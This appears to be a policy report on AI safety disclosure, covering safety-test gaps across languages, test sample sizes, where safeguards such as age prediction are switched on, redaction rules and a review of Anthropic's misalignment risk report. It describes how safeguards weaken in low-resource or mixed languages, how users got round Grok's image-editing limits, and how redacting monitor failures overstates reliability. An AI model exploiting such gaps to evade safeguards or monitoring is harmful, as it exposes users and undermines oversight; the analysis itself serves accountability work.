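| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scores almost as high on safety across the ten languages as it does in English, at least on average. The much older and smaller Llama model scores 44 points lower than it does in English.

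The language scores matter because a garbled answer can look like a refusal. Azime and colleagues often found that models failed to help with a harmful request only because they wrote nonsense or stopped halfway. In the governments' test, one model answered a Telugu question about a man in Yokohama partly in English, with facts about the actress Reese Witherspoon. That answer helps nobody do harm, but the developer can't count it as evidence that its safeguards work. If the developer's next model writes better Telugu, that model may carry out harmful requests that the old one garbled.

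Safeguards for speech can also be weaker in some languages than in others. *RedVox* (2026) tested eight models that respond to spoken requests. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest overall, but 9.9% of its responses were safe only because it had misunderstood the request. Voxtral, an open model, gave harmful responses to as many as 28% of requests in Spanish and French, 15 percentage points more than in English. Spanish and French have plenty of training text, so a developer cannot assume that only rare languages need testing.

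Wrongful refusals have also become rarer in at least one field, medicine. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages, with 400 answers per model in each language. GPT-4o refused none in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two of its 3,600 questions across all languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Lee and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction for Korean. Models generally gave less harmful information in Korean than in English. The test had 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information, of which the researchers wrote 496 and adapted 739 from an earlier English test. Many of the prompts used tricks such as role-play. When the researchers removed the tricks, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean than in English, but open models were less safe. The size and even the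 direction of a gap can therefore depend on how testers word their prompts.

These results show that the best models have narrowed the gap a good deal, but many others have not. A regulator can't infer one company's gap from another's, or a new model's from its predecessor's, so it needs figures for each model.

### What developers report by language

Anthropic tests the safety of its models in several languages but combines the results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports averages across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests without the instructions Anthropic adds in its own chatbot, and to 99.53% with them. With those instructions, it refused 0.34% of harmless requests.

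The chatbot's answers were harmful in 0.47% of cases across the seven languages, but the rate in a single language could be higher. If Anthropic used the same number of prompts in each language and all the failures were in Hindi, the Hindi rate would be about 3.3% (7 × 0.47%). Without the added instructions, it could be as high as 37%. Nothing suggests that the failures were so concentrated, and Anthropic grades this test strictly. But the company must know how many failures there were in each language, and it could have published all seven figures.

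Anthropic tests general ability in many more languages. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, and 93.0% on a test in English and ten Indian languages. These scores show that the model can answer exam questions in Yoruba, but not whether it will refuse to write a fake bank message in the language. Good Yoruba would make such a message more convincing.

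OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents its main safety results by topic, with separate scores for difficult real-world conversations, users under 18, agents, images and jailbreaks. The card shows that the model handles eating disorders better than its predecessor when the user is a teenager, but not whether this holds for a teenager who writes in Polish.

OpenAI has also reported a general ability score for a safeguard. Its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers models that classify content under a safety policy. The multilingual section gives their scores on a general knowledge exam in 14 languages, where they did as well as the ordinary models they came from. This shows that safety training did not damage their grasp of those languages, but a model that does well on the exam may still miss a scam written in Swahili.

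Some classifier developers already report results by language. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives its classifier's scores for individual languages in an appendix. *HaloGuard 1.0* covers 17 languages and reports missed harm separately from false alarms. It seems larger companies could present their results in the same ways.

### How an average hides a gap

Suppose 90% of the use of Cedar's chatbot is in English, where the violation rate is 1%, and the other 10% is in other languages, where the rate is 8%.

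- English: 90% × 1% = 0.9%
- Other languages: 10% × 8% = 0.8%
- Overall: 0.9% + 0.8% = 1.7%

An overall rate of 1.7% seems close to the English rate, but people who use other languages account for a tenth of use and almost half of the violations. Cedar could also lower the overall rate without helping them. Halving the English rate would reduce the overall rate to 1.25%. Winning enough English-speaking customers to raise their share of use to 95% would reduce it to 1.35%, even if nothing else changed.

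Splitting the results into "English" and "other languages" can still hide large differences among the latter. The 8% for other languages could be an average of 4% in Spanish and French, which together make up nine-tenths of non-English use, and 44% in Swahili, which makes up the remaining tenth.

Published research can understate gaps in a similar way. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models with 2,680 prompts, divided equally among English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A model scored 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for full compliance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 in all four languages combined. That difference of 0.12 understates the gap because the combined score includes English. The average for the other three languages is about 0.49, which is 0.16 below the English score.

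GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores in every language, but only because filters on the companies' servers blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The filters may well protect users in all four languages, but the scores don't measure the models themselves. A developer that reports results by language should therefore state which layers of protection were on.

### How many prompts a test needs

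If a tester runs n prompts and sees no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/n, as long as the prompts are a fair sample of what people ask. This is because the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true rate is p, and that chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 100 prompts, a test with no violations rules out only rates above about 3%.

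*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. With only 75 prompts, the true English rate could still be as high as 4%. The results are enough to show a gap between English and the other five languages combined, but not to rank the five, because the lowest rate (6.7% in Tagalog) and the highest (10.7% in Swahili and Bengali) differ by only three answers.

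Well-known safety tests vary a lot in size. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) lists MultiJail, with 3,150 prompts in ten languages, and XSafety, with roughly 28,000 in ten. If each test divides its prompts equally among its languages, a perfect result would rule out failure rates above about 1% in each language on MultiJail and about 0.1% on XSafety.

To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs to test about 3,000 prompts per language with no failures, or 60,000 for 20 languages. One failure would raise the requirement for that language to about 4,700. The prompts also have to be different requests. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 200 original requests into more than 216,000 prompts by translating and varying them, which is a good way to find weaknesses. But a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse a close variant, so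 3,000 variants provide less evidence than 3,000 separate requests. Developers should report both the number of original requests and the total number of prompts.

Lee and colleagues report that translating one task into Korean took 10 to 25 minutes, including a harmful prompt, a similar harmless one and the marking questions. Tasks that needed Korean institutions or places took 30 to 60 minutes. At those speeds, 60,000 tasks would take 10,000 to 25,000 hours to translate, or 30,000 to 60,000 hours if all of them needed local details. At $50 an hour (an invented wage), that would cost roughly $500,000 to $3 million. Cedar spends $80 million a year on refusal training and classifiers, so even the highest estimate is less than 4% of that. It could also reuse many of the prompts for its next model, although people would have to check the new answers.

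A developer needs far fewer prompts to find a large gap. If safeguards fail 8% of the time in a language, a test of 500 prompts would produce about 40 failures, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way, which is enough to distinguish 8% from 1%. Testing 20 languages this way takes 10,000 prompts. A sensible rule would require 500 prompts in every widely used language and 3,000 or more in the biggest ones. For biological weapons, even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high, and a developer should rely more on skilled testers who try to break the safeguards than on a count of ordinary requests.

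### A reporting table by language

A developer could report all of this in one table per model. Cedar's might look like this, with invented figures:

| Language | Harmful / harmless prompts | How Cedar produced them | Violation rate (95% upper bound) | Wrongful refusals | Unusable answers | Classifier: harm caught / false alarms | Who reviewed the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (US) | 3,000 / 1,000 | Written by staff | 1.0% (1.4%) | 2% | 0% | 95% / 0.5% | 12 employees |
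| Portuguese (Brazil) | 3,000 / 1,000 | Half translated, half written in Brazil | 2.0% (2.5%) | 3% | 1% | 90% / 1% | 4 native speakers |
| Swahili (Kenya) | 500 / 500 | Translated, then adapted by native speakers | 8.0% (10%) | 9% | 14% | 62% / 4% | 2 native speakers |
| Estonian | 100 / 100 | Translated by software | 0% (3%) | 4% | 6% | Not tested | AI judge only |
| Amharic | None | | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | |

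Estonian has the lowest violation rate in the table, but the evidence for that rate is some of the weakest. The true rate could be three times the English one, and no Estonian speaker has read the answers. The Swahili figures look much worse but come from a better test. Readers need to see the number of prompts and the reviewers next to the rates, so that Cedar does not look worse than a competitor just because it tested more carefully.

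The column for unusable answers separates refusals from answers that failed to comply only because they were garbled or off the subject. In Swahili, 14% of Cedar's answers were unusable. If its next model writes better Swahili, readers will know to check whether the violation rate has risen.

Developers should also describe how they produced the prompts, because translated and localised prompts can give different results. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, prompts with local groups and events produced fewer harmful answers on average than plain translations for seven of eight models, but they also exposed failures that the translations had missed. A company that switched from translated to localised prompts could therefore report an improvement without changing its model.

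A table like this can't cover every way people speak. Nigerian Pidgin is close to English, but in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers 15 percentage points more often in Pidgin than in English. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research finding that safeguards also weaken when people mix two languages in one sentence, as many do. Developers can't test every dialect, but they can easily name the one they tested. Someone in Lagos could then see that Cedar's "English" means American English, and a regulator could ask Cedar to test Pidgin next.

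Publishing the table would also show attackers which languages have weak safeguards, but they could soon find that out themselves, as with classifier results. At a violation rate of 8%, someone who tries 12 unrelated forbidden requests in Swahili has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Researchers already publish such rates for open models, and the table contains none of the prompts. A developer could send results on weapons only to the regulator, and briefly delay publishing those on fraud or self-harm while it fixes the problem.

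A company might respond to such a rule by shortening the list of supported languages that SB 53 requires it to publish. Its model would still answer in the languages it dropped, and people would still use them. The duty to report should therefore depend on use. For example, it could apply to every language in which a product has more than a million monthly users, whether or not the developer lists it as supported. Cedar could still write "not tested" for Amharic, but it would have to publish that entry.

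## Whether safeguards are switched on in every market

A safeguard that passes every test in English can still be unavailable in Ireland or Nigeria if the developer has not switched it on there. It can also be missing from one product in a country where it works in another, a gap that testing the model in more languages would not reveal. OpenAI's trusted contact feature, for example, lets an adult name a friend or relative whom ChatGPT may alert if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of suicide. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the feature began rolling out in May 2026 to adults with personal accounts in "supported regions", but not to Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces. A student using ChatGPT through a university workspace therefore doesn't have the feature there, although a flatmate with a personal account might.

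### Age prediction in Europe

ChatGPT's age prediction model uses signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when it is active and the user's stated age to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. If the user seems to be under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the rollout on 20 January and added that the EU would follow "in the coming weeks to account for regional requirements".

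More than three months later, OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) still described the feature as one that "will come to the EU soon". OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, gives no EU launch date. But it explains how to verify an age in Italy and says that adults who do so are exempt from age prediction, so the feature has probably reached at least one EU country. A parent in Vienna could not find out from the three documents whether it is on in Austria.

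In August OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with study tools, break reminders and stronger default protections. According to its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), teenagers enter it automatically if they state their age or the system estimates that they are under 18. The announcement names no countries, and the help page limits the automatic switch to "eligible" accounts.

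European teenagers had some protection during the delay. Those who gave their real age when they signed up already received the extra safeguards. OpenAI also says it applies a more protective default to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. The delay mainly affected teenagers who had claimed to be adults, the group age prediction is meant to find.

The affected market could be large. Better Internet for Kids (2026), in a note of an April meeting with OpenAI staff, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at around 900 million. If a tenth were in the EU (an invented share), 90 million people would have been using ChatGPT without age prediction, and OpenAI could still have truthfully said that 90% of its users had it.

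### Available, on and in use

Some safeguards are available everywhere but protect only the people who set them up. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced that the controls were available to all ChatGPT users from 29 September 2025, but a parent and a teenager have to link their accounts to use them. In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, but it can't alert parents who haven't linked accounts. If 3% of teenage accounts were linked (another invented figure), the controls would be inactive on the other 97%, even though they were available to all. A developer should report both the share of users who can use a safeguard and the share who have it switched on.

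Safeguards can also depend on how people reach a chatbot. ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) on 13 July 2026, and people there can message it without a ChatGPT account. When a teenager does so, a parent has no account to link and age prediction has no account history to examine. If OpenAI applies its protective default on WhatsApp, a 14-year-old may be safer there than in an account with a false birth date. The release note about WhatsApp covers images, voice notes and usage limits but not safeguards, so parents can't tell from it whether the default applies.

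### Grok and the places "where it's illegal"

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress real people in photographs. Users generated and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

X first limited image editing to paying users. TechSpot reported that this stopped free users only when they replied publicly to the Grok account. They could still edit images on the desktop site, by pressing and holding a picture in the X app, or in Grok's standalone app, which had not changed.

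On 14 January 2026 X announced two further restrictions, which DW, the German broadcaster, quotes:

- The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user.
- X would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also explains that the first restriction, on editing, applied worldwide and the second only in some countries. But Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, that the limit on editing applied only where such editing was illegal. X could have prevented this confusion with a short table showing which functions were restricted in each country.

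The worldwide restriction covered the Grok account but not the edit button. The Washington Times (2026) found the next afternoon that free users could still alter pictures by clicking on an image and selecting that button. A developer that reports only which countries a safeguard covers would miss this kind of gap.

A block by location also doesn't protect people in that location from images made elsewhere. TechSpot reports that X blocks generation in several places, including the UK. If someone in a country without the block generates an image of a woman in Leeds, the British block doesn't help her, and she may never have used X. For safeguards that protect people other than the user, a developer should also report what share of requests worldwide the safeguard covers.

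When a safeguard depends on local law, the countries it covers can change without any announcement. Vergnolle notes that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. If that ban makes it illegal throughout the EU to generate the images X described, X's rule would now require the block in all 27 member states. Only a dated list of the countries where the block applies would show whether X had added them.

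The European Commission opened an investigation in January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is also examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before deploying those functions, as the Digital Services Act requires for changes with a critical impact. The case was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle published her article. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act had mentioned Grok, and she argues that they should have covered it because it is either part of X's service or a related system. A report on market coverage could also leave out products if the company chose which ones to include, so it should start with a full list of the products that use the model.

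### Why a safeguard is missing, and when that is defensible

Companies have a good reason not to apply every country's laws worldwide. Some governments ban insults to the president, and a chatbot that obeyed such a ban everywhere would restrict speech in countries where such insults are legal. This argument is much weaker for sexualised images of real people who have not consented, because the harm to them doesn't depend on where the user lives. A worldwide block would also stop some harmless images, such as a swimwear model's pictures of herself, but X accepted this when it restricted editing for everyone.

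Age prediction raises privacy concerns because it analyses adults' behaviour as well as children's, and some adults then have to send a selfie or an identity document to prove their age. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in February 2025 that age assurance must be "the least intrusive possible", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*. A delay of a few months to meet that standard is defensible. OpenAI's phrase "regional requirements" is harder to defend because it doesn't identify the rule, so outsiders can't tell whether the company was waiting for a regulator or had given the work a low priority.

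OpenAI brought another feature, Computer History, to Europe faster than age prediction. Computer History records a user's activity in selected apps and websites. OpenAI launched it on 13 August 2026 outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and extended it to Pro users there a week later. The feature is optional and off by default, so it may have needed less legal work than a system that assesses users automatically. A regulator would still have reason to ask why age prediction took so long, though the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI neglected it.

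A chatbot that refers a suicidal user to a crisis line has to give a number that works where the user is. The American number, 988, is no use to someone in Nairobi. Boorghani's *OpenAI's parental controls are out*, a repost of a news article, lists several American services and, for other countries, a network called Befrienders Worldwide, which has helplines in 48. A chatbot available in 150 countries and relying only on this network would have no number for 102 of them. Many of those countries have other helplines, but somebody has to find them and regularly check their numbers, hours and languages, since a disconnected number could do real damage. If a country has no working line, the developer can't be blamed for failing to refer people to one, but it can still have the chatbot give the emergency number and encourage the user to contact someone they trust.

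Small countries often wait longer for safeguards because the cost per person is higher, as election safeguards show. A chatbot that directs voters to official information needs the right authority, dates and registration rules for each vote, and preparing these costs about as much for a small country as for a large one. If the work costs $50,000 per election (an invented figure), that is 0.05 cents per voter in a country with 100 million voters and 5 cents in a country with one million. A small developer can reasonably start with the largest elections, but a company with billions of dollars in revenue has little excuse for leaving out the others.

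Some companies may have too few staff to do such work anywhere. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She gives an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for the last quarter of that year, or about one safety employee for every 28 to 42 million users. A team that size could not have checked local laws and helplines in 150 countries.

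ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), a Reuters report, says that OpenAI introduced age prediction as it prepared to allow adult content. Adding the safeguard before the risk makes sense, but a company that introduces safeguards according to its sales plans may leave out countries where it has no new feature to sell, even though teenagers there can still ask about self-harm.

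Companies already track commercial features by country. OpenAI's release notes list when advertising started in Australia, New Zealand and Canada (April 2026) and in the UK (June), and the date when people in Vietnam could start paying with MoMo, a local payment service. For trusted contact, a suicide alert feature, the same notes give only "supported regions" and a link to another page for eligibility. OpenAI could also publish the date this feature launched in each country.

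### Products that other companies run

Many people use a model through another company's product. Suppose Cedar sells access to its model through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send prompts and receive answers. One customer uses it to build a homework app for teenagers. Cedar receives the prompts, but the app's maker holds the account histories that an age prediction model would need. The app's maker also decides whether parents get any controls.

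The table shows what usually happens to each safeguard outside the developer's own app.

| Safeguard | Another company's app, using the interface | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Included | Included, but users can train it away |
| Safety instructions added to each chat | Only if the app's maker writes them | Only if the user writes them |
| Misuse classifier | Works if the developer scans this traffic | Missing unless the user installs one |
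| Age prediction and parental controls | Missing unless the app's maker builds them | Missing unless someone builds them |
| Human review and account closure | Developer can close the app maker's account, but often can't identify the person using the app | None by the developer |

Without the added instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about 11 times as often in Anthropic's tests. A company that connects to a model without writing similar instructions may therefore get harmful answers much more often than the developer's own chatbot gives them.

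When a cloud company resells a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer's classifier protects users only if the cloud company runs the classifier too. The developer can require this by contract and report how many of its resellers have agreed.

When people download a model's weights and run it themselves, the developer can't reliably count them or see which safeguards they have kept. The developer should disclose this and list the safeguards built into the weights, but leave these users out of its coverage percentages, because it would have to guess how many there are.

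### Counting countries and counting users

A safeguard's market coverage can be expressed as the share of users in places and products where it is on. Suppose Cedar offers its chatbot in 150 countries and has 100 million monthly users. It switches on alerts to an emergency contact in the United States (22 million users), the UK (6 million), Canada (4 million) and Australia (3 million).

- Countries covered: 4 ÷ 150 = 2.7%
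- Users covered: 35 million ÷ 100 million = 35%

A company could reach 90% of its users while leaving 100 countries without a safeguard, so a user count alone would hide its neglect of small countries. It could also switch the safeguard on in dozens of tiny states and leave out India, and a country count alone would still make its coverage look thorough.

The 35% is also too high if the alerts don't work in every product. If a fifth of Cedar's users in each country reach the chatbot through a partner's messaging app, without a Cedar account, the alerts cover only 28% of users (35% × 80%).

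The total should include only people who could need the safeguard. For age prediction, the most useful total would be the number of teenage users, although a developer can only estimate it, partly because teenagers lie about their age. If a safeguard applies to one product, the total should also leave out people who can't use that product. When OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, in September 2026, it did not offer them to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, so it would be wrong to count those subscribers as lacking protection from dots.

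Cedar could report its market coverage in a table like this one, which again uses invented figures. The table covers only products that Cedar runs or supplies directly to a partner. In this example, a fifth of users in each country use the partner's app.

| Safeguard | On since | Countries | Users covered | Where it is off | Reason | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | March 2026 | 123 of 150 | 68% | EU | Irish privacy regulator is reviewing the use of behavioural data | February 2027 |
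| | | | | Partner's app | No account history | None; everyone gets the teenage settings |
| Emergency-contact alerts | June 2026 | 4 of 150 | 28% | Ireland, New Zealand | Reviewers not yet trained on local services | March 2027 |
| | | | | 144 other countries | No reviewers | None |
| | | | | Partner's app | No account to link | None |
| Crisis-line referrals | January 2025 | 90 of 150 | 93% | 45 countries | Helplines not yet checked | June 2027 |
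| | | | | 15 countries | No working helpline found | Checked every year |
| Block on undressing real people | January 2026 | 150 of 150 | 100% | Nowhere | | |
| Official voting information | September 2026 | 6 of 38 with a national vote in the next year | 71% of users in those 38 | 32 countries | Cost | 10 before their votes; none for 22 |

Cedar's most useful entries give a specific obstacle, because outsiders can check it. A journalist can ask the Irish regulator whether it is really reviewing age prediction, while a phrase like "regional requirements" is too vague to check. Dates also help. If Cedar listed February 2027 this year and October 2027 the next, readers would see an eight-month delay and could ask for the reason.

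### What a regulator can ask about other countries

National regulators usually have power over what a service does to people in their own country. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, reports that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom noted that the Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see, so Ofcom probably could not use the Act to make X block Grok deepfakes in Kenya.

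Requiring a company to disclose where a safeguard is on demands much less than ordering it to switch the safeguard on abroad, and the disclosure can help a regulator at home. If Cedar told the Irish authorities that emergency-contact alerts were impractical, the authorities could point out that the alerts work in Britain, in the same language. A regulator also has a direct interest in foreign gaps when the harm crosses borders. British police can't protect the woman in Leeds if they don't know that users elsewhere can still generate pictures of her.

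Regulators in smaller countries may gain the most from disclosure. X announced its location-based block two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Other governments were also pressing X, so the timing doesn't show that Ofcom caused the change. But Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and few small countries can make a comparable threat. If their regulators could see which protections X had introduced elsewhere, they could at least ask for the same ones.

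A company could object that such questions go beyond the regulator's legal powers, so each question should relate to a domestic duty. British law, for example, requires a platform to update its risk assessment before significantly changing its service. Ofcom could reasonably ask whether the platform had made the change elsewhere first, which safeguards it used there and what went wrong. Companies could also answer at regular intervals. Ofcom (2026) has already received X's first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag.

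Comparisons between countries can also help governments that want more censorship. If a government learns that a chatbot refuses to discuss a protest movement in a neighbouring country, it may demand the same refusal at home. The table should therefore cover a fixed list of safeguards against harms such as fraud, self-harm, child sexual abuse and non-consensual images, and leave out restrictions on political speech. Developers should publish those restrictions separately and label them as government-imposed, so that nobody mistakes them for safety work.

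## Who sees the information and who checks it

Anyone in Ireland with a Cedar account can check whether emergency-contact alerts are turned on there. People outside the company can't as easily confirm that it employs 40 alignment researchers, and very few people should see the prompts that get past its biological weapons classifier. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify who receives each piece of information and who verifies it.

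### Four routes

A developer can publish information on its website, where anyone can read it and later hold the company to it. It can file a report confidentially with a regulator, as California's large developers do with their summaries of the risks from internal use. It can let an auditor examine its records and publish only the verdict. If it sells shares to the public, it must also make securities filings, and investors can sue over false statements in them.

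The table sorts the main items by the route that seems to suit them best.

| | Public page | Confidential filing | Auditor's access | Securities filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering practice | Threat models, version tested, size and results of tests, who can stop a release, incident dates | Detailed weapons results, unfixed weaknesses, design of internal monitoring | Raw test logs, planted violations, records of release decisions | Risks that could affect the company's finances |
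| Money, staff and compute | Yearly staff and spending by category; quarterly compute shares | Fortnightly compute figures | Payroll, contracts, chip logs | Company totals to compare with the safety figures |
| Coverage by language and market | Results for each language; dated list of countries and products | Weapons results by language | Prompts, answers, settings in each country | Usually nothing |

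Security is a reason to withhold only a few of these items from the public. Trade secrets are more often a reason to delay publication, as with the quarterly compute averages, than to prevent it.

One reason to publish safety reports is to let people compare companies. If Cedar reports only to California and Birch only to Brussels, neither regulator can compare them, and neither can a school choosing between their chatbots. Publishing on a company's own website isn't always enough. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often withdraw old documents or bury them several layers deep. A regulator could solve this by keeping a dated public copy of each report.

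Companies usually take more care over a statement if someone can sue them for it, which is a reason to put safety disclosures in securities filings. But investors would hardly notice if a company with billions of dollars in revenue cut $500,000 from its Swahili safety tests. Companies that have not sold securities to the public also don't have to make such filings.

### California's rules on redaction and false statements

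SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. No official has to approve the redactions in advance.

A developer may not need to redact an embarrassing result, because the law requires only a summary of each risk assessment. A company that leaves the result out of the summary can argue that it has no redaction to explain.

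Readers also need to know whether the missing material would have changed their conclusions. The evaluation group METR ran a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. California could require a similar statement, although it would be more believable from an outside evaluator than from the company that made the redactions.

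SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only large developers face fines, of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.75 million an hour in the first half of 2026, so it would earn the maximum fine for one violation in about 16 minutes. A public lawsuit over safety would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

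The ban does not cover statements a company made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This is fair, but it leaves honest mistakes unpunished, and they can last a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed earlier. Somebody had to look at the system itself to find the gap. If the company had said during those months that the classifier was working, the statement would have been wrong but probably legal.

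### What companies publish voluntarily

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

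The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. Companies that had signed earlier tended to do better, and Apple had only about five months to act on its commitments and write about them.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17%. Three of the 30 questions covered this: whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. The average implies that about eight of the 48 answers from the 16 companies were yes. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM, had no yes answers.

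Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they could not find sufficient public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly. Some of the 16 companies also build few models of their own, so the commitment to protect weights hardly applied to them. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it catches disloyal employees, but it could still say that an auditor had checked its protections and when.

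Companies that get a yes on the same question can also differ widely. One question was whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. A company with 400 reviewers and one with four could both get full marks if they had published suitable documents. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had changed anything because of their promises. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggest a public progress report after six months.

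The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, covers a wider range of subjects. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models, including training data, risk reduction and economic impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), its third edition, found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. According to Stanford University (2025), the 13 companies fell into three groups, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM scored highest.

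Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says this was the first edition to revise the original indicators, and the index also added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Adding companies can lower the average, but it can't explain why Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31. Either Meta disclosed less, or the new indicators covered things it had never disclosed, and the two totals alone don't show which.

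IBM led the transparency index but scored zero on weight security in the study of the White House commitments. A company can be open about its training data and silent about security, so a regulator using either study should look at the answers to individual questions and not just at the total.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the other nine. The gap was biggest in "upstream" matters, which concern how a company builds its model, where the four received around five times as many points on average. This may be because a bank can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers, while someone who downloads a free chatbot has no such leverage. If so, companies are least likely to volunteer information about the products the public uses most.

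### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. It rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in the previous report. Anthropic also has a fuller internal version, so an outsider who reads both can judge how reliable the public one is.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not change its conclusions.

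METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. An inspector might pass a weak bridge because no heavy lorries use it yet, but that doesn't prove the bridge is strong. Similarly, if a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, that reason becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. A developer should therefore state how much of its safety case would still hold if the model were more capable than its tests suggested.

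The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had carefully read all 186 public pages would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to correct the mistake.

Even honest redactions can make a safety monitor look more reliable than it is. An example of a monitor failing helps attackers more than an example of it working, so security redactions tend to remove the failures. Suppose a company plants 20 violations to test its monitor, which catches 14. The company publishes those 14 cases and two of the misses, but withholds the other four because they would show people how to avoid the monitor. Readers see 14 successes in 16 cases, or 88%, when the true rate is 70%. The company could prevent this by publishing the total of 14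 out of 20 and keeping only the details of the misses confidential.

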